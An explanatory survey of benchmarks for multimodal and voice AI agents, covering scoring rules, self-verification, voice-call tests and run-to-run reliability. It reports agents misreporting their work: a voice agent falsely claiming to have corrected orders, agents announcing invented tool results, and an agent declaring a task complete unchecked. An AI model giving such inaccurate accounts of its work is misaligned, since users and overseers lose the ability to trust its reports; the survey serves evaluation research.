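In May 2026, the leaderboard on TOBench's web page, *Task-Oriented Omni-Modal Evaluation Harness*, listed no newer models. Later models have results on other tests of finished work. On WildClawBench, which has 60 tasks, some multimodal and some text-only, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 67.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 64.7%. In *OmniaBench* (2026), the leading models fully solved only about half the tasks, and many of the other attempts were partly complete.

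The most recent evidence comes from Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026), in *MKA*, a Google DeepMind benchmark of 200 professional tasks. The systems work from blueprints, X-rays, maps and charts, and usually have to produce a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. Instead of requiring every check to pass, the researchers give partial credit:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\, e_{ij}}{\sum_j w_{ij}}$$

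The weight $w_{ij}$, from 1 to 5, reflects how much experts think criterion $j$ matters. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.3% and Gemini 4 Carbon 71.9%, a difference within statistical noise. On the criteria that the previous generation of models had not mastered, they scored 56.6% and 54.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored lower.

This 73.3% isn't comparable with TOBench's 41.0%, because MKA gives partial credit while TOBench requires every check to pass. The difference therefore doesn't show that systems nearly doubled their success in six months. An MKA task has 71 criteria on average, so a score of 73.3% leaves roughly 19 unmet, and probably few of the files would pass under TOBench's rule. Partial credit is better for tracking progress, because it distinguishes the wedding budget with one chair too many from an empty spreadsheet. The all-must-pass rule is better for judging whether a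 file is ready to send, which is what a user wants to know. Testers should calculate both scores, since they can use the same checks.

### Long tasks that depend on a detail in a picture

Scoring is laborious when the output is a finished file. *AGENTVISTA* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with 209 tasks that each end in a short answer, such as a price or a name. Reaching that answer takes many steps. In one task, the system has to match the flooring in several pictures, identify the right room, look up the product and calculate what it would cost to cover the floor.

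The researchers started from more than 300,000 real images and removed tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve without tools. Gemini 3 Pro did best of the 14 models, solving 57 tasks (27.27%). GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 followed with 24.40%. GPT-5 averaged almost 13 rounds of tool calls per task. The results predate the GPT-6 and Gemini 4 models.

Su and colleagues analysed the failures of four models, and in all four the most common error was misidentifying something in the picture. The models often zoomed in on the right area but misread a blurred or subtle detail, then searched for the wrong thing. Made-up knowledge was the next most common error. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, labelled the errors, so the exact share of each error is less reliable than the ranking.

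### Whether the system checks its own work

Many of these failures would have been easy to see in the finished file. In the published run of the hotel task, the agent looked at the astronaut picture, judged it good and put it on the slide. It then extracted the slide's text, which still contained the template's placeholder, "Welcome Title". The agent concluded that the presentation looked good, confirmed that the files existed and declared the task complete. It never looked at the finished slide, where the elements overlapped.

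Liu and colleagues distinguish three versions of this failure. An agent may not check at all, may check something that can't reveal the fault, such as whether a file exists, or may check the components but not the finished result. The hotel run shows the last two. In the dinner request, an agent would make the same mistakes if it proofread the Spanish text and confirmed that an audio file exists but never listened to it.

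Benchmarks rarely measure directly whether an agent knows that it has failed. Chen and colleagues found three that do in their October 2026 survey of agents that operate computers and robots. Two of them involve robots, which leaves one of the 23 benchmarks for other multimodal agents. A check by the tester doesn't count, because it doesn't show whether the agent knew.

Chen and colleagues recommend reporting how often an agent accepts a failed result and how often it rejects a good one. Suppose an agent makes 100 recordings, of which 30 are wrong, and reports a problem with 12 of the wrong ones and 7 of the good ones. It has accepted 18 of the 30 wrong recordings (60%) and rejected 7 of the 70 good ones (10%).

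| | System reports success | System reports a problem | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 wrong recordings | 18 | 12 | 60% wrongly accepted |
| 70 good recordings | 63 | 7 | 10% wrongly rejected |

The system's verdict is right 75% of the time, compared with 70% if it always reported success. Its error rates show that it misses most of its own failures.

AgentVista tested how well a model chooses among its own finished answers, which isn't quite the same as checking one answer but also requires the model to recognise good work. Gemini 3 Flash attempted each task 16 times, and at least one attempt was correct on 51.67% of the tasks. When the same model chose the best of the 16 attempts, its choice was correct on only 30.62%. On about a fifth of the tasks, it had produced a correct answer but failed to choose it.

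Recognising a fault is useful only if the system can repair it, so a tester should also compare runs with and without the check. MKA includes a rough version of this comparison. When Singh and colleagues removed the tool for viewing images, Gemini 4 Carbon lost about 5.9 points on the harder criteria and produced 40% more output tokens as it tried to work around the loss. The agent used that tool both to read its source files and to inspect its results, so the drop doesn't show how much inspection alone helped. Removing the viewer made no difference to the score on GDPval, an earlier benchmark of professional work, so a benchmark like that can't measure the benefit of an agent inspecting its results.

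### Finding the part at fault by substitution

When a task fails, the most obvious error is often caused by an earlier one. A tester can find the source by replacing one stage's output with a correct version, running the remaining stages, and measuring how much the success rate rises. This method extends the earlier comparison between a system's own interpretation of a request and the correct one.

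Suppose a system plans 100 typed requests like the dinner request correctly but succeeds on 60. The tester reruns the requests with a correct caption, then with a correct English message, and so on.

| What the tester supplies | Requests that succeed | Gain over the row above | Stage responsible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60 | | |
| Correct caption | 78 | 18 | Captioner |
| Correct English message | 84 | 6 | Writer |
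| Correct Spanish text | 90 | 6 | Translator |
| Correct recording | 100 | 10 | Speech tool |

The gains add up to the 40 failures, and the captioner accounts for almost half of them. A developer who listened only to the failed recordings might have blamed the speech tool.

The tester must measure each gain from the row above. Supplying a correct Spanish text also removes the effect of any mistake in the caption and the English message, so comparing its 90 with the original 60 would attribute 30 failures to the translator instead of 6. A perfect translator alone would fix at most those 6, because some of those requests may also have had a bad caption. Since a system's results vary from run to run, the tester should repeat every row, including the original one, before acting on a difference of six requests.

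Published studies often use weaker versions of this method. *WeAgent-MMSearch* (2026) reports that, on a test that requires finding a particular image, a trained search agent answered 30.22% of questions correctly overall and 77.78% when it had found the image. This suggests most errors come from the search, though questions with easily found images may also be easier to answer. To rule that out, the tester would have to give the agent the right image for every question.

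Removing a tool is another common approach, and Su and colleagues tried it on AgentVista.

| Tools available | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 27.27% | 17.70% |
| Search only | 26.32% | 13.40% |
| Image processing only | 20.10% | 17.22% |
| None | 18.18% | 13.40% |

Gemini lost only two tasks without image processing, and Claude lost only one without search. Gemini still solved 38 tasks with no tools, two thirds of its full total, so much of its score reflects what the model can do alone. Removing a tool measures how much it contributes now, while substituting a perfect one measures how much it could add. For example, removing a tool that always returns useless output wouldn't lower the score, even though that tool may be the part most worth replacing.

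The tester can also keep the model and replace the code around it. In *WeAgent-MMSearch*, Kimi K2.6 averaged 55.09% across eight benchmarks with a general-purpose orchestration layer called Hermes and 58.42% with one built for visual search. The effect varied widely by benchmark. The score rose from 20.01% to 33.78% on the one that requires finding a particular image, but fell slightly on MMSearch-Plus.

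Substitution is harder when one model reads the photograph and writes the message without producing a caption. The tester can still add a correct caption to the request alongside the photograph. If the message improves, the model probably misread the photograph; otherwise, the fault is more likely in the writing or a later step.

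## What is lost when the conversation is spoken

A tester can also isolate the effect of speech by keeping the task, the tools and the correct outcome the same and having the user speak instead of type. If the same model handles both versions, any change in the success rate comes from speech.

In a typed chat, one side finishes before the other begins, but a phone call is full-duplex, meaning that both sides can talk at once. Callers interrupt, cough, speak to someone else in the room, or murmur a backchannel such as "mm-hmm" to show that they are listening. The system has to work out, usually within a second or two, which of these sounds need a response.

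### A phone call from a simulated customer

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turns 278 text-based customer-service tasks into phone calls. The system plays an agent for a shop, an airline or a telecom company, and passes if it leaves the company's database in the right state and tells the caller what the task requires. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, says in *𝜏-voice* that the tasks, tools, policies and scoring are identical to those in the text version.

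The simulated caller works in four steps.

1. GPT-4.1 writes the caller's next words, including "um" and spelled-out letters.
2. A speech synthesiser reads them in the voice of one of seven invented callers.
3. The program adds any background noise and reduces the sound to telephone quality.
4. The two sides exchange audio in slices of 200 milliseconds, and both can speak in the same slice. Every two seconds while the agent talks, a language model decides whether the caller should interrupt or murmur.

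The simulation can pause between slices, so GPT-4.1 has time to write without creating silences on the line. The caller also receives the agent's words as text, so it can't mishear them.

In the clean condition, callers have American accents, stay quiet while the agent talks and have no background noise, though the audio is still telephone quality. The realistic condition adds varied accents, street or household noise, gaps in the audio, interruptions, coughs and remarks to other people.

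In one realistic call, a customer wanted an easier jigsaw puzzle for her child and a corrected address on her account and orders. The agent, Gemini Live, first looked her up under an email address she had never given. It later made only one of the four required changes, correcting the address on her account. It falsely claimed to have corrected the orders as well, and it never exchanged the puzzle.

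### Which text score to compare with

The three voice models date from late 2025 and early 2026.

| Model | Text | Clean speech | Realistic speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 85% | | |
| GPT-4.1 | 54% | | |
| xAI's Grok Voice Agent | | 51% | 38% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | | 49% | 35% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 Flash | | 31% | 26% |

Ray and colleagues conclude that voice agents retain only 30–45% of text capability, based on comparing the agents' scores under realistic conditions with those of GPT-5, which reasons before it answers. They also conclude that, for most providers, most of the loss appears even with clean speech. This conclusion depends on which text model is used for comparison, as the gaps for the best voice model show.

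| Text model | Gap with clean speech | Gap with realistic speech | Share already present with clean speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 34 points | 46 points | About three quarters |
| GPT-4.1, which does not reason first | 3 points | 16 points | About a fifth |

Results also varied widely among the three kinds of company, which the averages don't show. On telecom tasks with clean speech, Grok scored 58%, well above GPT-4.1's 34% in text. With clean speech on retail tasks, GPT-Realtime-1.5 scored 10 points below GPT-5, and realistic speech lowered its score by another 26 points.

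The comparison with GPT-5 changes both the model and the channel, so it can't show how much speech alone lowers the score. Later results suggest that the speech models' lack of reasoning explains a good part of the gap. In April 2026, xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, a speech model with reasoning, scored 67% according to Sierra, 29 points above the previous best. A cleaner test would add a speech recogniser and a synthesiser to a text model whose score in typed conversation is known. Ray and colleagues list such pipelines as future work.

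The drop from clean to realistic speech is better evidence because both conditions use the same model. On the 114 retail tasks, the researchers also added each difficulty separately.

| Added to clean speech | Gemini | GPT-Realtime-1.5 | Grok |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | −4 | −4 | −2 |
| Accents | −1 | −11 | −18 |
| Interruptions and other sounds from the caller | −11 | −14 | +4 |
| All three | −15 | −26 | −10 |

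Accents alone lowered Grok's score more than all three difficulties combined, so chance must play some part in the separate figures. The accents also came from a synthesiser that followed a written description of each caller, so a company that serves people with a particular accent should test with recordings of real speakers.

### Newer scores

Voice scores have risen quickly. Sierra put the best score at 30% in August 2025, eight months before Grok's 67%. The exact level is less certain, because *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, an article from May 2026, gives 52.1% for the same Grok model in a run by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. This 15-point difference between two runs of one benchmark is larger than many of the differences between models.

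The newest broad comparison is Artificial Analysis' *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, a ranking of speech models from late 2026. The table below gives some of its results.

| Model | Customer-service tasks | Turn-taking tests | Simple tasks with real people | Preference rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phonic 1 | 79.9% | | 92.3% | 1012 |
| GPT-Live-1 with Astra | 74.5% | 94.9% | 87.4% | 1027 |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 71.6% | 97.0% | 94.8% | 1059 |
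| Gemini 3.8 Live, extended thinking | 68.6% | 91.9% | 89.1% | 966 |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 45.7% | 95.7% | 91.5% | 931 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 30.1% | 96.1% | 93.2% | 1074 |

The first column is labelled τ-Voice 2.0. Artificial Analysis' *음성 대 음성 벤치마킹 방법론*, a description of the firm's methods, warns against comparing version 2.0 with version 1.0. Version 2.0 has 50 tasks for each kind of company, uses a newer model as the caller and has only two voices, so it covers fewer accents. However, the ranking's scores for GPT-Realtime-2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live are the same as in May, before the firm switched versions, so some of the column may come from version 1.0. GPT-Live-1 also ran with a different caller setup and extra instructions.

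*Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-Live-1 stood at 84.7% on English tasks on Sierra's own leaderboard at the end of October. That nearly equals the 85% that the best text models scored around the start of the year. These scores don't prove that speech no longer lowers performance, because a fair comparison needs the same backend model in text on the same version of the tasks.

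The column for real people covers short jobs such as booking a dental check-up or ordering two pizzas for under $45. Even in August, the best success rate was 94.7% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). GPT-Realtime-2.1 completes 91.5% of these jobs but only 45.7% of the customer-service tasks, so success on simple bookings is a poor guide to how a system will handle a billing dispute.

English scores also overstate how well systems work in other languages. *EVA-Bench Goes Multilingual* (Bogavelli, 2026) extends EVA-Bench, a test with 213 business scenarios. Le Fil IA's *EVA-Bench devient multilingue* (2026), a machine-written summary, reports that scores across six systems and nine languages averaged 17 points below English for accuracy and 11 points below for conversational experience. Accuracy fell by 35 points in Japanese and 6 in German.

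### Completing the task and holding the conversation

A system can complete a task and still be exhausting to talk to, so Ray and colleagues also measured the conversation itself under realistic conditions.

| Measure | Gemini | GPT-Realtime-1.5 | Grok |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average delay before replying or falling silent | 1.14 s | 0.90 s | 1.15 s |
| Responds when it should | 69% | 100% | 83% |
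| Starts talking before the caller has finished | 21% | 14% | 84% |
| Ignores sounds that need no response | 54% | 6% | 57% |

The second row averages how often the agent answers a turn and how often it stops within two seconds of an interruption. The last row averages how well it handles backchannels, coughs and remarks to other people.

GPT-Realtime-1.5 responded to nearly every sound, including coughs and "mm-hmm". A system that stops talking at any sound will score 100% for yielding to interruptions, just as a system that asks for clarification on every request will catch every unclear one.

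A system can also score well by staying silent, because it never responds to a cough. EVA-Bench guards against this by setting the turn-taking score to zero for the whole conversation if the system leaves even one user turn unanswered. *DUPLEXWORLD* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) adopts this rule and summarises EVA-Bench's main finding as a trade-off between accuracy and conversational experience, with no system doing well on both.

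Their own benchmark supports the same conclusion. They wrote 156 scenarios and ran 144 of them, which produced 3,825 scored conversations with five systems. The best system at completing tasks, Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, completed 49.0% on the first attempt, and the systems that handled conversation best were not the best at completing tasks. Systems that more often did less work than a task required also tended to succeed less often (a correlation of −0.85).

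Bhosale and colleagues use the same twelve measures for banking, insurance, travel, healthcare, logistics and guiding someone on a walk through an unfamiliar city. One system's success rate ranged from 20.0% to 67.4% across these domains. On the walk, the agent has a map and the walker's approximate position but doesn't know which way the walker is facing. The walker keeps moving while the agent talks, so a correct instruction can be out of date by the time the walker hears it. Typed customer-service tasks don't have this problem. No system completed more than 53.3% of the walks.

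The two versions of Gemini 3.8 Live in the Artificial Analysis ranking show how the trade-off can appear within one product. Extended thinking raised success on customer-service tasks from 30.1% to 68.6%, but the version without it did better on turn-taking and the simple tasks. People also preferred that version, and the ratings imply that it would win about 65% of direct comparisons with the other. Grok Voice 3.0 does well on every measure in the ranking, so the trade-off may be weakening.

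### Misheard names and numbers

A misheard word does the most damage when it becomes a tool argument. In τ-Voice, the agent must identify the caller before doing anything else, so one wrong letter in a surname can block the whole task. Agents often got names and email addresses wrong even when the caller spelled them out.

Word error rate is a poor measure of how well a speech recogniser preserves exact values, such as emails and account numbers. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) reports results for two recognisers on 300 recordings containing 1,482 such values. Both had a word error rate of about 10%, but Whisper large-v3 preserved 87.31% of the values and Parakeet preserved 78.81%. If a call needs three values and the errors are independent, Whisper would get all three right about 67% of the time and Parakeet about 49%.

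A voice agent can recover from a mishearing by reading back what it heard or asking for the spelling. Artificial Analysis's τ-Entity test includes this step. In each of its 200 tasks, the agent phones a customer to collect one missing detail, such as a medicine's name. The agent makes the call three times, once with ordinary sound, once with heavy line noise and once with strong speech effects, and gets credit only if it submits the right value every time.

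The tester should compare the tool argument with what the caller was supposed to say, not with the transcript. If the same recogniser supplies both the transcript and the argument, they will match even when both are wrong. Microsoft's *Audio Evaluation for Voice Agents* (November 2026) recommends scoring the recording itself for a similar reason.

Better hearing would fix only some of the failures in τ-Voice. Two annotators examined tasks that text models completed but most voice agents failed even with clean speech. They attributed 34 failed calls to the agent. Of these, 10 began with a mishearing and 13 with faulty reasoning or a wrong action. On tasks that most agents completed only with clean speech, mishearings and faulty reasoning each accounted for 16 of the agents' 43 failures.

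### Hesitations and self-corrections

People often pause in the middle of a request or change it as they speak. If the user says "Send it to Grandma, no, wait, to Aunt Rosa", a perfect transcript contains both names, but the system should pass only Aunt Rosa's name to the tool.

*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests voice systems with recordings of real, hesitant speech and requests that need several tool calls. GPT-Realtime did best, with a success rate of 60.0%. Failures with speakers' self-corrections and multi-step reasoning were among the most persistent across all the systems.

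Pauses need a separate measure, because an agent that mistakes a pause for the end of a turn will start acting on half a request. A tester can play recordings that contain natural pauses and count how often the agent stays quiet during them. The test should also include finished requests, so that an agent that never responds can't pass. Lin and colleagues found that Gemini Live 3.1 was the fastest, at 4.25 seconds, but took its turn only 78.0% of the time. A pipeline of separate models always took its turn but needed 10.12 seconds.

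The choice of turn-taking test can change which model scores higher. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports that GPT-Live-1 scores 30 points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full Duplex Bench. On Artificial Analysis's selection from the same family of tests, GPT-Live-1 with Astra scores slightly lower than GPT-Realtime-2.1.

### Interruptions while a tool is running

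Joi-Bench-Task, published in November 2026, examines how agents handle a user who speaks while they are still working or reporting results. In its main scenarios, the user makes five requests whose tools take 60, 15, 5, 5 and 5 seconds. While the tools run, the user asks for one result before the others, withdraws a request or adds a sixth. In others, the user interrupts a spoken report of five items to ask for a pause or ask a question.

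The simulated user times each interruption by the state of the tools or by how much of the report has played, so the interruptions are comparable across agents. Each column below covers 20 cases per agent, so one case is worth five points.

| Agent | All results reported, no change | All results reported after an addition | Resumed after a pause | Resumed after a question | Items omitted after a question |
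| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-Live-1 | 90% | 55% | 100% | 90% | 7% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 85% | 75% | 80% | 30% | 61% |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 85% | 65% | 5% | 0% | 80% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 80% | 50% | 95% | 55% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 60% | 50% | 90% | 70% | 66% |

Grok and Gemini reported the added result every time but left out at least one of the six results half the time. The agents also answered every question that interrupted a report but often failed to resume it. A test that checked only the response to the latest remark would have missed both faults.

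The paper's headline result, that no agent completed more than 55% of the changed requests, sounds worse than these figures because a scenario appears to count only if the agent reported everything in all three changed versions of it.

The omissions may occur because a system can send speech to the user's device faster than the device plays it. When the user interrupts, the device discards whatever it has not played. If the system counts everything it sent as heard, it will resume too late in the report. The tester therefore needs a record of the audio that played, because the omission would not appear in a log of the text the model generated.

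When a request was withdrawn, GPT-Live-1 suppressed the unwanted result in only 40% of cases, compared with 85% or more for the other four agents. An unwanted result is merely annoying when the tool looks something up. If the tool sends a message to the grandmother, the tester should also check whether the agent stopped the tool call.

### Silence during long calls

A user who types can see that a system is still working, but a caller who hears silence can't tell whether it is. In τ-Voice, the simulated caller asks whether the agent is still there and hangs up after two unanswered attempts. Gemini left 4% of turns unanswered with clean speech and 19% in realistic conditions.

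In Joi-Bench-Task, the user asks about progress twice during a 60-second tool call. GPT-Live-1 answered 92.5% of the time and the other agents at least 97%. But the measure counts any reply, so "almost done" scores the same whether or not it is true. In the recordings with changed requests, Grok and Gemini sometimes announced invented results before the tools had finished. A stricter test would compare each progress report with the tool's actual state.

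The tester should also time how long a finished result waits before the user hears it. In Joi-Bench-Task, the average wait was between 4 and 7 seconds with one tool. With several, it ranged from 18 seconds for GPT-Realtime-2 to 51 seconds for Grok. Grok's interface doesn't let the agent speak again until every outstanding result has arrived, so even with a better model, a result that is ready after 5 seconds would have to wait for a tool that takes 60.

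## Consistency when the same request is repeated or reworded

Most benchmarks run each task once and count the successes. If a system gets the grandmother's Spanish message right four times in five, a single run records either a success or a failure, and the tester doesn't learn that the other result was possible.

Averaging over many tasks removes only some of this luck. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks, with two orchestration layers and two settings for randomness. Each configuration's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A new model that beats an old one by two or three points in a single run may therefore be ahead only by chance.

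Scores on individual long tasks vary much more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), where agents operate business software, one of three runs of the same task scored zero, while another completed the first stage and then stalled. On a different task, a Claude Opus model and a Qwen model had the same best score of 0.80, but the Qwen model could not reproduce it.

### Why results differ at temperature zero

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely token, so identical requests should produce identical replies.

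Models often give different replies to the same request because computers round numbers, and the order of an addition can change the rounded result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order of its calculations. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in a blog post by Willison (2025), identifies this varying load as the main cause of differing replies. The rounding differences are tiny, but *M-GATE* (2026) explains that they are occasionally large enough to reverse the ranking of two candidate words with nearly equal scores. The model then chooses a different word, and the rest of the reply follows from it.

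*GYROval* (2026) describes the lab's experiment, in which 1,000 runs at temperature zero produced 80 different replies. After the calculations were changed so that they no longer depended on the number of requests, all 1,000 replies were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that 50 trials of one prompt produced three or four different replies before the change and one afterwards. Such fixes can slow a model by about a third. According to *GYROval*, commercial services don't guarantee identical replies.

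These differences grow in agents because each step depends on the previous ones. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens and then used different strategies. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation in the runs' scores.

Setting the temperature to zero can also change how well a system performs. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. If a model answers a true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time at normal temperature, it will always answer correctly at zero, and if it is right 40% of the time, it will always be wrong at zero. This removes the variation between runs but increases the variation between questions. Testers should therefore use the setting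 that users get and repeat the runs.

### At least one success, or success every time

Two scores summarise repeated runs. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all $k$ succeed. With one attempt, both equal the ordinary success rate. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives the standard way to estimate pass@k, and *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer-service agents. GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the τ-bench tasks on average, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

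To estimate either score, a tester runs the task $N$ times, counts the successes $C$, and considers every possible group of $k$ runs:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-C}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{C}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

The left fraction is the share of groups in which every run failed, and the right fraction is the share in which every run succeeded. Suppose the dinner request succeeds in four of five runs. The five runs form ten pairs. Every pair contains a success, so pass@2 is 1.0. In six of the pairs, both runs succeed, so pass^2 is 0.6.

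Putting the observed success rate into the formulas for independent attempts underestimates pass@k and overestimates pass^k on average. For the observed rate of 0.8, this method gives 0.96 for pass@2 and 0.64 for pass^2. The better estimates also assume that attempts are independent. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that they often aren't, for example because an outage affects several attempts or one attempt leaves behind a file that helps the next.

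The tester should calculate the scores for each task before averaging, because two systems with the same success rate can differ enormously.

| System | Success rate | pass@5 | pass^5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the others | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Succeeds half the time on every task | 50% | 97% | 3% |

Real systems fall between these extremes. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 507 text-based business tasks 20 times each, resetting the database before every attempt. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.50% of attempts and completed 47.53% of tasks all 20 times. If it had a 66.5% chance on every task, it would have completed only about 0.03% of them all 20 times, so its failures were concentrated in particular tasks. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.70% of attempts, completing 89.35% of tasks at least once but only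 10.93% all 20 times.

A high pass@k is useful when somebody can recognise the good attempt. A programmer can test five versions of a program, but a user who speaks no Spanish can't pick the best of five Spanish recordings, so pass^k is more relevant to that user. Retrying also doesn't help with faults that recur. On one group of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), 11 of 13 agents never got all three attempts at a task right, and the failures persisted across attempts.

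### A reliability study of 15 models

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of repeated and reworded requests. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. They used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, after excluding 24 with errors.

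Each agent attempted every task five times at temperature zero, or at the default temperature if the model didn't allow it to be changed. GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and fragments. In separate tests, the researchers made tool calls fail with a probability of 0.2 and changed the format of data and tool interfaces.

Five of the study's twelve measures concern repetition and rewording. All run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. In the table, $p$ is a task's success rate over the five runs.

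| What the measure compares | Calculation | Example with the dinner request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcomes | $(2p-1)^2$, averaged over tasks | Four successes in five runs score 0.36 |
| Kinds of action | 1 minus the average difference between two runs' proportions of each action | Two runs that use the same four tools score 1 |
| Order of actions | 1 minus the average normalised edit distance between two runs | "Caption, write, translate, speak" and "caption, translate, write, speak" score 0.5 |
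| Resources | $e^{-v}$, where $v$ is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged over resources such as cost and time | Costs of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 12 cents score 0.37 |
| Rewording | Accuracy on rewordings divided by accuracy on the original wording, with a maximum of 1 | A fall from 80% to 60% scores 0.75 |

The difference between proportions is measured with a standard quantity, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The overall reliability score is the average of three parts: consistency across runs; robustness to rewording, faults and format changes; and how well the agent's stated confidence predicts its success. Safety is reported separately because an average could hide a rare but disastrous action.

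Over the 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA, but overall reliability rose only moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low for all models. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order, and their use of resources varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve a task in more ways. Models that reason before answering were generally more reliable, but not significantly more consistent on τ-bench.

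Most models handled the faults and format changes well, but the fault test was mild. According to the published pseudocode, the testing code retried failed calls up to three times, so only about 2% of calls would have ended in a fault. Rewording caused more trouble. Most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead to a completely different web search.

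The agents also rated their confidence after each task. In newer models, especially Claude, average confidence was closer to the actual success rate, although overconfidence was still common on τ-bench. Models improved less at distinguishing their successes from their failures, and on GAIA some recent ones got worse. Newer models broke fewer safety rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund.

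These results come from one orchestration layer per benchmark. The τ-bench results cover 26 tasks, so each task accounts for almost four percentage points. The study also predates the GPT-6 and Gemini 4 models.

### Reading outcome consistency beside accuracy

The outcome measure needs particular care, because it rewards consistent failure as much as consistent success.

| Successes in five runs | Outcome consistency | pass@2 | pass^2 |
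| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A system that improves from no successes to four therefore sees its consistency score drop from 1.00 to 0.36. This may partly explain why reliability rose so little as accuracy improved. On GAIA, some models were more consistent on harder tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest this was because the models kept failing those tasks.

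The score also depends on the number of runs. If the true success rate is $q$ and the system makes $K$ independent attempts, the expected score is

$$(2q-1)^2 + \frac{4q(1-q)}{K}$$

An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run ($q = 0.5$) should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average. With one run, every agent scores 1. Scores from studies with different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable without a correction. A simple correction replaces the average score $S$ with $(KS - 1)/(K - 1)$, where $K$ is the number of runs. This changes the 0.2 to 0.

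For most purposes, a tester can report the success rate and pass^k and use outcome consistency to investigate the failures. A system with a 60% success rate and high outcome consistency fails on the same tasks each time, so a developer can reproduce the failures and a user can learn which tasks to avoid.

### Making a rewording test fair

Some of the example rewordings that Rabanser and colleagues published change the request, as some of AudioGPT's reworded prompts do. One original prompt asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewording names France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify them, and the test can miss a weakness. In an example from a different style of rewording, "3 checked bags" becomes three bags "with me", which could mean hand luggage, so an agent that reads it that way can be wrongly marked as failing.

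The ratio of accuracies can also miss changes in individual tasks. Suppose an agent completes the first five of ten tasks with the original wording and the other five with the new wording. Its accuracy is 50% both times, so it scores a perfect 1, although every result changed. A smaller problem is that the score is capped at 1. Chance losses lower the score but chance gains can't raise it above 1, so even an agent unaffected by wording would score slightly below 1 on average.

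The tester should run each version several times to separate the effect of wording from ordinary variation between runs. If the original dinner request succeeds in four of five runs, we would expect one failure among five rewordings even if wording had no effect. If the system consistently failed on "make sth short for grandma from this pic, say it in spanish", that would be evidence that the wording matters. The tester can then report the share of tasks on which the system succeeds with every wording, along with its average success rate.

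### Is consistency always good, and does it need its own test?

One objection to Rabanser and colleagues' approach is that variety can be desirable. A brainstorming tool that always produces the same ideas is not much use, and an agent that can take several routes may cope better with an obstacle. The researchers reply that testers can leave out or reweight measures that don't suit the application.

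That is a reasonable answer. Outcome consistency depends only on whether each attempt succeeds, so the wording of the grandmother's message can vary without affecting the score. The objection is stronger against the measures of action order and resources, which penalise variety even when every result is good. Those measures matter more to a company that has to audit each step or plan its costs.

The other objection is that models will become reliable as they become more capable, because an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues agree that perfect accuracy implies consistency, but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. Two models with equal but imperfect accuracy can fail in very different ways.

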